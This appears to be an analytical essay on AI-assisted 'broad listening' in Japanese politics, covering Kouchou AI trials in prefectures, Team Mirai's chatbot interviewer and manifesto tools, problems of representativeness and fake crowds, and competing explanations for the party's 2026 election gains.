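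Iwate Prefecture tried Kouchou AI free of charge with Boots, a consulting company, using comments from workshops on happiness and from schoolchildren. In Iwate Prefecture's *県民の多様な声の可視化をAIで支援する『ブロードリスニング』の検証結果について*, officials praise the speed and expect residents to find the maps easier to follow than a long list of answers. They planned to consider the tool for large surveys and for drafting major plans, and to prepare staff to operate it. The trial is weaker evidence than Hiroshima's because the officials report no comparison between the output and a human reading. One of the maps covers only 177 remarks by primary school pupils about lessons, which an official could read in a morning.

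### Which parties use it?

In a talk recorded on SayIt, Audrey Tang claimed that all the major parties, meaning the ruling party and the two largest opposition parties, were using broad listening that year. After the October 2024 election, those were the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the Constitutional Democratic Party and the Japan Innovation Party.

The clearest case is a smaller party, the Democratic Party for the People. In an early 2025 leaflet featuring Anno, it invited people to send their views by telephone, through a Google form or with a hashtag on X. The party said it would use AI to collect and analyse these views, and that humans would continue to decide its policies. It did not name the software.

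The evidence about the LDP concerns other kinds of tool. Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, a sympathetic article from March 2026 that draws on an interview with Anno, reports that the LDP had agreed to start using two of his party's programs. One explains bills and the other shows political funds, so neither collects voters' views. Tang gave no example for the Constitutional Democrats or the Innovation Party. Tang also described broad listening as a process in which people react to one another's ideas. The Democratic Party for the People's leaflet promised only to collect messages for a model to sort, which falls short of that standard. The claim may be partly right, but it isn't established.

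### Team Mirai's tools

Anno founded Team Mirai on 8 May 2025. In July the party won 1,517,890 votes (2.6 per cent) in the national proportional vote for the upper house, and Anno took its one seat. In the general election of 8 February 2026 it won 3,813,749 proportional votes (6.66 per cent) and 11 seats in the lower house. Schneier on Security rounds this vote up to "nearly four million". The party's vote would have earned it two more seats in the Kinki region, around Osaka, but it had no eligible candidates left on its list there.

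The party has a Broad Listening Headquarters, headed by Naoki Kato, who does not sit in parliament. The party's first seat brought in about $1 million in public funding, which Anno began using to hire engineers. The 2026 result raised the funding to about $5 million.

Some of the party's programs collect opinions, while others explain politics or organise supporters:

| Program | What people do with it | Main purpose |
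|---|---|---|
| AI Interviewer | Discuss an issue with a chatbot that asks about their experience | Collecting views |
| AI Policy app | Ask about the manifesto and suggest changes | Collecting views |
| Gikai | Read plain summaries of bills and ask questions about them | Informing |
| Marumie | See where political money comes from and goes | Informing |
| Action Board | Take on volunteer tasks and record them | Organising supporters |

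A campaign can also learn about voters from a tool meant to inform them, as the 2024 campaign did when it analysed the questions AI Anno couldn't answer. But someone who looks up a bill in Gikai is looking for information, and shouldn't be counted as having given the party an opinion on it.

Before the 2026 election, the AI Policy app gathered more than 38,000 questions and more than 6,000 policy suggestions. By March, people had spent about 8,000 hours with the AI Interviewer, which was introduced in 2025. One consultation asked whether to change the number of seats in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Schneier and Sanders report that its AI-written summary reduced more than 36,000 messages to thirteen main findings, with dozens of references to individual comments. That count includes the chatbot's own messages, and most conversations were short, so the number of people who contributed much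 must be far smaller.

Schneier and Sanders trace Team Mirai's chatbot interviewer more to the manifesto on GitHub than to the maps. Unlike either, it can ask follow-up questions. Kouchou AI has to infer the problem from a comment such as "applying for bulky waste collection", but an interviewer can ask what went wrong. It could also ask the parent whose nursery closes at six whether later hours or a shorter commute would help more. This makes the answers richer, but the interviewer also informs people about the subject and sometimes challenges their reasoning, so what they say at the end may differ from what they would have written on their own. Anyone reading the results would need to see the chatbot's questions alongside the answers.

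By the summer of 2026, Team Mirai was trying to spread its methods without growing quickly. Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that the party decided at its first convention, on 18 July, to work with government and opposition parties case by case. Its engineers were building software in Nagatacho, the political district, and it was holding study meetings on AI for other parties' lawmakers. A lawmaker from the Democratic Party for the People, which had once put Anno on its leaflet, complained that Team Mirai was serving the ruling coalition's interests. The party also planned to limit its candidates in the spring 2027 local elections, so officials and politicians outside the party will decide whether most town halls use such tools.

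## Whether AI-assisted listening represents the public and changes policy

A politician who promises to listen to the people may mean that she will collect views that match the public's, keep anyone from rigging them, let them affect her decisions, or help people reason with each other. The Japanese projects did much better on some of these than on others.

### One writer, twenty dots

Suppose Tokyo collects posts about daily life. Fifteen parents each write once to ask for later nursery hours, and one man writes twenty times, in different words, to ask for a night bus to the airport. If the model extracts one point from each post, the map shows 15 dots for nursery hours and 20 for the night bus, so one person in sixteen accounts for 57 per cent of the dots.

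When posts carry an account name, a simple remedy is to print the number of authors beside the number of dots. This isn't possible with an anonymous web form. The area a group covers can also mislead. In notes for a *Public Opinion Map Study Group*, Nishio warned that on a map built from votes, a group's area reflects how much its members' opinions vary, not how many members it has. He added the warning because people often misunderstood this.

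Counting authors does not correct for who chooses to write. Tanihara and Odanaka (2024), in *Japan's Twitter Sphere does not Reflect Public Opinions*, collected 335,820 posts that mentioned the LDP on the day before the 2021 general election. They labelled 1,500 by hand and trained a language model on the labels to classify the rest. The model classified 52.4 per cent of posts as against the party, 18.9 per cent as in favour and 28.6 per cent as in between, but the LDP won the election. Tanihara and Odanaka also cite work by Toriumi on the 2020 Tokyo election, which Koike won easily even though posts critical of her outnumbered the rest.

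The comparison is rough, since a ruling party attracts complaints and can win without most voters liking it. The result also depended on whether retweets were counted as comments. Posts in favour of the LDP averaged 9.5 retweets and hostile ones 4.3, so counting retweets would have made opinion in the same day's data look more favourable to the party.

Surveys also suffer from self-selection, though less severely. After the 2024 race, Tokyo's election commission sent questionnaires to 4,000 voters and got 1,809 back. Almost nine in ten respondents said the election had interested them, although turnout was only about 61 per cent, which suggests that people with more interest in the election were more likely to reply. The commission can at least calculate a response rate because it knows how many people it asked, which isn't possible for posts collected through a hashtag.

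Anno accepts most of this. He told Schneier and Sanders that the tools may attract an unrepresentative group and that the AI may distort what people say, so he uses them to find views he would otherwise miss, not to measure how many people hold them. For that purpose, the night bus belongs on the map even if only one person wants it.

It's a good reply, but people who never write don't add to the range of views either. Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, heard that three opposition parties were about to use the method and asked Anno whether listening to a divided social network would leave behind the silent majority in the middle. According to an AI-edited transcript in Nishio's notes, *Minister Hirai Digital talks about Mr. Yasuno* (the machine translation garbles both names), Anno agreed that this was an issue and said his team was trying to make the result less biased than what people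 see on their timelines. Better selection of posts can do that, but it can't add the opinions of people who don't post.

Published reports have not always kept to Anno's modest aim. Tokyo's officials called everyone who answered the 2050 consultation "Tokyo residents". Nishio credited the new tourism category to the many comments on the subject, which treats the number of comments as a reason to act. *A Review of the House of Representatives Election Analysis in Broad Listening* (Nishio, 2024) includes a chatbot's draft article about the *news zero* project. The draft lists representativeness as an open problem, yet presents the project as a way to visualise voters' voices. If a report is meant to show only the range of views, its makers could draw every cluster the same size.

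### Fake crowds and identity checks

The man who wants a night bus is at least sincere. A lobby could run a hundred accounts and use a language model to give each one its own street, children and spelling mistakes. Software can detect a message that many people have pasted, but it has much more trouble detecting a hundred reworded versions, which look like independent agreement.

Suspicion of manipulation can do damage even if none occurs. Peter Chai and Charles Crabtree, in *The Untold Story of Japan's Election* (2026), report that online critics feared input from abroad could influence Team Mirai's policies. *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), a New York Times article republished by Malaysia's The Star, mentions conspiracy theories that the party's engineers belonged to a Chinese influence operation. Neither article offers evidence of foreign influence, but a party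 that accepts anonymous suggestions can't easily show where they came from.

In 2024, Anno proposed using My Number for direct votes. Audrey Tang liked how he combined this with broad listening and open-source software, according to posts in *2024-06 Broad Listening* (2024). If people also had to verify their identity with My Number before commenting, someone who posted twenty times would count once, even if they used several accounts. The map could then show how many people were behind each cluster, and the organisers could exclude anyone who didn't live in Tokyo.

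Japan's Digital Agency warns that the law allows My Number, the national identification number, to be used only for specified administrative tasks in fields such as social security, tax and disaster response, so a party can't just ask people for it. But the My Number card also has a chip with an electronic certificate, which can confirm someone's identity without the number.

Even so, the check would exclude people without a card, and it might deter a nursery worker who wants to complain about a city-run nursery without the city knowing who she is. A system that verified people once and then gave them pseudonyms would reduce the fear of being identified, though people would have to trust it. Campaigns could also no longer use ordinary posts on X. The check wouldn't stop a trade union from asking 5,000 real members to write in, but that is a normal part of politics.

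Whether verifying participants' identities is worthwhile depends on what the organisers want to report. A search for ideas needs little verification, because an idea's value doesn't depend on who submitted it or how many accounts they have. Organisers who want to publish numbers do need verification, but a random sample would be better, since verified participants are still volunteers and may not represent the public.

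### What happens to a suggestion

Showing that a comment changed a decision requires dated copies of the comment and of the text before and after it. Anno's manifesto on GitHub provides these, so the RSV vaccine suggestion is a clear case. Schneier and Sanders add that public funding for the vaccine became national policy nineteen months later, but they give no evidence that the manifesto contributed to this.

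According to morshoto's notes on a talk by Anno, in *colab conf*, the 2024 campaign received over 100 proposed changes in 15 days and accepted about 85. For the 2025 manifesto, Team Mirai added Idobata, a chatbot that turns a conversation into a proposed change, so people no longer needed to understand GitHub. The party accepted 348 of about 9,700 suggestions, or 3.6 per cent.

The Idobata chatbot made it much easier to submit an idea and produced 98 per cent of those suggestions, but the party accepted only 190 of its suggestions, about 2 per cent. The party accepted 158 of the roughly 200 suggestions that came by other routes. This rate was far higher, though the exact figure is uncertain because the published numbers are rounded. Some of these other suggestions were probably corrections by people close to the party, and people who can use GitHub may write more usable proposals.

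Anno decides which proposals to accept. Schneier and Sanders think this keeps him accountable for the manifesto, and they are right that voters need someone to hold responsible. AI has not made politicians and elections unnecessary, although an enthusiast on X imagined in June 2024 that it eventually would by identifying what citizens really needed.

HennyGe Wichers argues in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026) that any system for listening gives somebody power over which voices and problems get through. The code Team Mirai released for its chatbot contained a list of "NG" ("no good") words that limited the chatbot's answers on some issues. Wichers says it is unclear whether the party knew about the specific words. According to Chai and Crabtree, the list added to concerns that Team Mirai lacked clear positions on some controversial subjects. The chatbot also relied on Claude, whose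 maker, Anthropic, sets its own restrictions. If a chatbot steers people away from a subject, readers of a summary of its conversations may conclude that nobody cared about it.

The effect of public comments on policy is harder to trace in local government. Tokyo rearranged its policy fields after the 2050 consultation, and Hiroshima circulated its findings among departments, but neither linked particular comments to decisions. After visiting Taiwan, Anno reported that use of Join, the government's participation platform, had declined and that the platform had lost its best-known advocate when Tang left office. He concluded that people tire of taking part unless they can see results. A town hall could show them by publishing what it decided, and why, beside each cluster of comments.

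### Reasoning with other people

France's Great National Debate of 2019 shows how different collecting opinions can be from discussing them. Wichers describes around 10,000 town-hall meetings, almost 19,000 local books of grievances, 21 citizens' assemblies and 1.9 million online contributions. The assemblies came closer to deliberation, while the online platform mostly gathered views. A Talk to the City map would have made the online contributions easier to read, but the contributors still wouldn't have discussed them with one another.

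Anno replies that the map is only the beginning. In the talk morshoto attended, he described a middle step in the listening cycle, when the campaign works with people to refine their ideas before reporting back. In 2024 that step took place on GitHub, among people who were comfortable using it.

Schneier on Security makes a bolder claim for Team Mirai's AI Interviewer, calling it "a deliberative reasoning process that scales". One of the interviewer's better conversations, on 18 October 2025, lasted forty minutes. The chatbot asked whether the Diet should have fewer seats, why that would bring it closer to the popular will, and what difference it would make to cut only proportional seats. The respondent eventually set the details aside and said they wanted a smaller Diet because it needed to prove it could reform itself, a reason that an opinion poll would not have recorded.

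This is good interviewing and may well help someone think. But the respondent never had to persuade a supporter of a small party that might lose its seats. Team Mirai publishes the conversations anonymously, so other people can read the argument but can't question the person who made it. By 7 December 2025, the tool had conducted more than 8,200 interviews totalling about 5,000 hours, an average of about 37 minutes each. Schneier and Sanders say most conversations were short, so a minority of long ones must account for much of the time.

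Wichers defends Team Mirai on different grounds. She contrasts its tools with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a group can agree on. Its designers tested it on more than 5,700 people and treated convergence as success. She objects that they decided in advance that agreement was the goal. Team Mirai's chatbot gathered questions and suggestions without trying to reconcile them, and the party then took positions that voters could reject. This is a fair defence of the tools as part of politics, but it implies that they mainly inform politicians, which is a weaker claim than the one in Schneier's essay.

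### Press coverage before and after the vote

When the 2024 race officially opened on 20 June, Jiji Press' *首都決戦、最多56人届け出 小池都政の評価が争点* (2024) named five of the 56 candidates, Koike, Renho, Shinji Ishimaru, Kuniaki Shimizu and Toshio Tamogami, but not Anno. After the vote, he complained on TBS's *news23* that television had not covered him for even a second, according to viewers' posts in *Diary 2024-07-10* (2024). He argued that AI Anno had news value because it answered questions better than "AI Yuriko", an AI version of the governor. Arab News Japan's *Candidates turn to social media in Tokyo governor race* (2024) had opened with AI Yuriko. Anno's absence from Jiji's list makes his complaint about television believable, though it is a candidate's grievance and not a measurement of airtime.

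Editors had some reason to be selective about which candidates to cover. *Policy wasteland* (2024), in the magazine of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, noted that many were running only to disrupt the race or profit from it. Still, the editors chose poorly. Yoshihiro Sasada of Nihon University writes in *変わるテレビの選挙報道* that established media presented the election as Koike against Renho. Ishimaru, who had spread clips of his speeches online, beat Renho by about 375,000 votes. Sasada also describes an earlier by-election in Tokyo where many outlets, worried about fairness, waited until after the vote to report that one group had harassed its rivals.

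The lack of coverage also narrowed what Anno could hear, since people who relied on television had little chance of finding his hashtag.

Interest grew quickly after the election. Nippon TV was working with Anno's team by October, and *Debugging democracy* (May 2026) introduced him as the founder of Japan's "hottest political party" and called his 2024 campaign quixotic. Journalists writing about a winner tend to assume that he won because of whatever made him unusual.

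### Why people voted for Anno and Team Mirai

Anno's 154,638 votes in 2024 can be explained without a new technology. The abstract of *2024 Tokyo Gubernatorial Election* (2026) describes growing distrust of parties and growing support for independents since the 1990s. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Election Administration Commission (2024), Ishimaru won 1.66 million votes as an independent, and Satoru Utsumi, who ran for a small political group, won 121,715. Anno finished about 33,000 votes ahead of Utsumi, a gap small enough to have arisen without broad listening.

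Anno, who was one of the candidates, co-wrote a paper about X with Miyazaki and colleagues. They describe how the candidates' campaigns differed but don't show which activities won votes.

Most accounts of Team Mirai's success in February 2026 point first to its position on the consumption tax, which is 8 per cent on food and 10 per cent on most other things. Chai and Crabtree say Team Mirai was the only party to reject a cut outright. It instead proposed lower social insurance premiums and tax relief for families with children. Mamiko Shimizu, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *A confidence vote that reshaped Japanese politics*, also links the party's gains to this position, as do the analysts in the New York Times article.

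In a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, if 80 want a tax cut and eight parties promise one, those parties win an average of ten votes each. The only party against the cut can win nearly seven by attracting a third of the other 20 voters. Chai and Crabtree cite a survey of 50 economists in which 88 per cent doubted that removing the tax on food would help the economy. Economists are a tiny part of the electorate, but the survey suggests that opposing the tax cut was a respectable position as well as an unusual one.

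Others emphasise the party's style. Tobias Harris, founder of the advisory firm Japan Foresight, told the New York Times that voters may have liked its "neither left nor right" approach to solving problems. Asia Times calls the party non-ideological and technocratic, and compares it with Singapore's government. Anno told foreign correspondents in March that the party made gains because voters wanted practical solutions rather than ideological confrontation.

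An exit poll in Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026) fits this explanation. Team Mirai won 11.4 per cent of voters who support no party, well above its share of the whole vote, though the LDP won 25 per cent of them. Sources agree less about the age of Team Mirai's voters. Schneier on Security associates the party with young, urban voters, while the exit polls in the New York Times article show it did particularly well among city residents in their 40s and 50s.

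The argument that listening was the cause comes mainly from Schneier's essay with Nathan Sanders. They say the party reviewed dozens of public suggestions on the tax before deciding what to propose. Wichers similarly thinks listening helped the party find voters whom other parties had neglected. This is plausible, but Schneier and Sanders also write that the party "maintained" its position, so the suggestions may have confirmed a decision it had already made.

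Direct participation was also too small to explain the result. Even if each of the nearly 39,000 questions put to the chatbot had come from a different Team Mirai voter, those voters would make up only about 1 per cent of the party's proportional vote. Suggestions fell from about 9,700 for the 2025 manifesto to roughly 6,200 through the 2026 app, while the party's vote grew two and a half times. The programs and campaigns differed, so the two years aren't directly comparable, but these figures give no sign that more suggestions brought more votes.

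Listening could still have helped indirectly, since people may like a party that asks for their opinion even if they never give it. The party's other software may also have mattered. Shortly before the election, its Action Board recorded about 100,000 volunteer actions a day, including posters, leaflets and reposts, which broadcast a message rather than gather opinions. The tax position is the best-supported explanation, because it clearly separated Team Mirai from its rivals on the campaign's main issue. But the exit polls show who voted for the party, not why, so nobody can yet say how many votes it won by listening.
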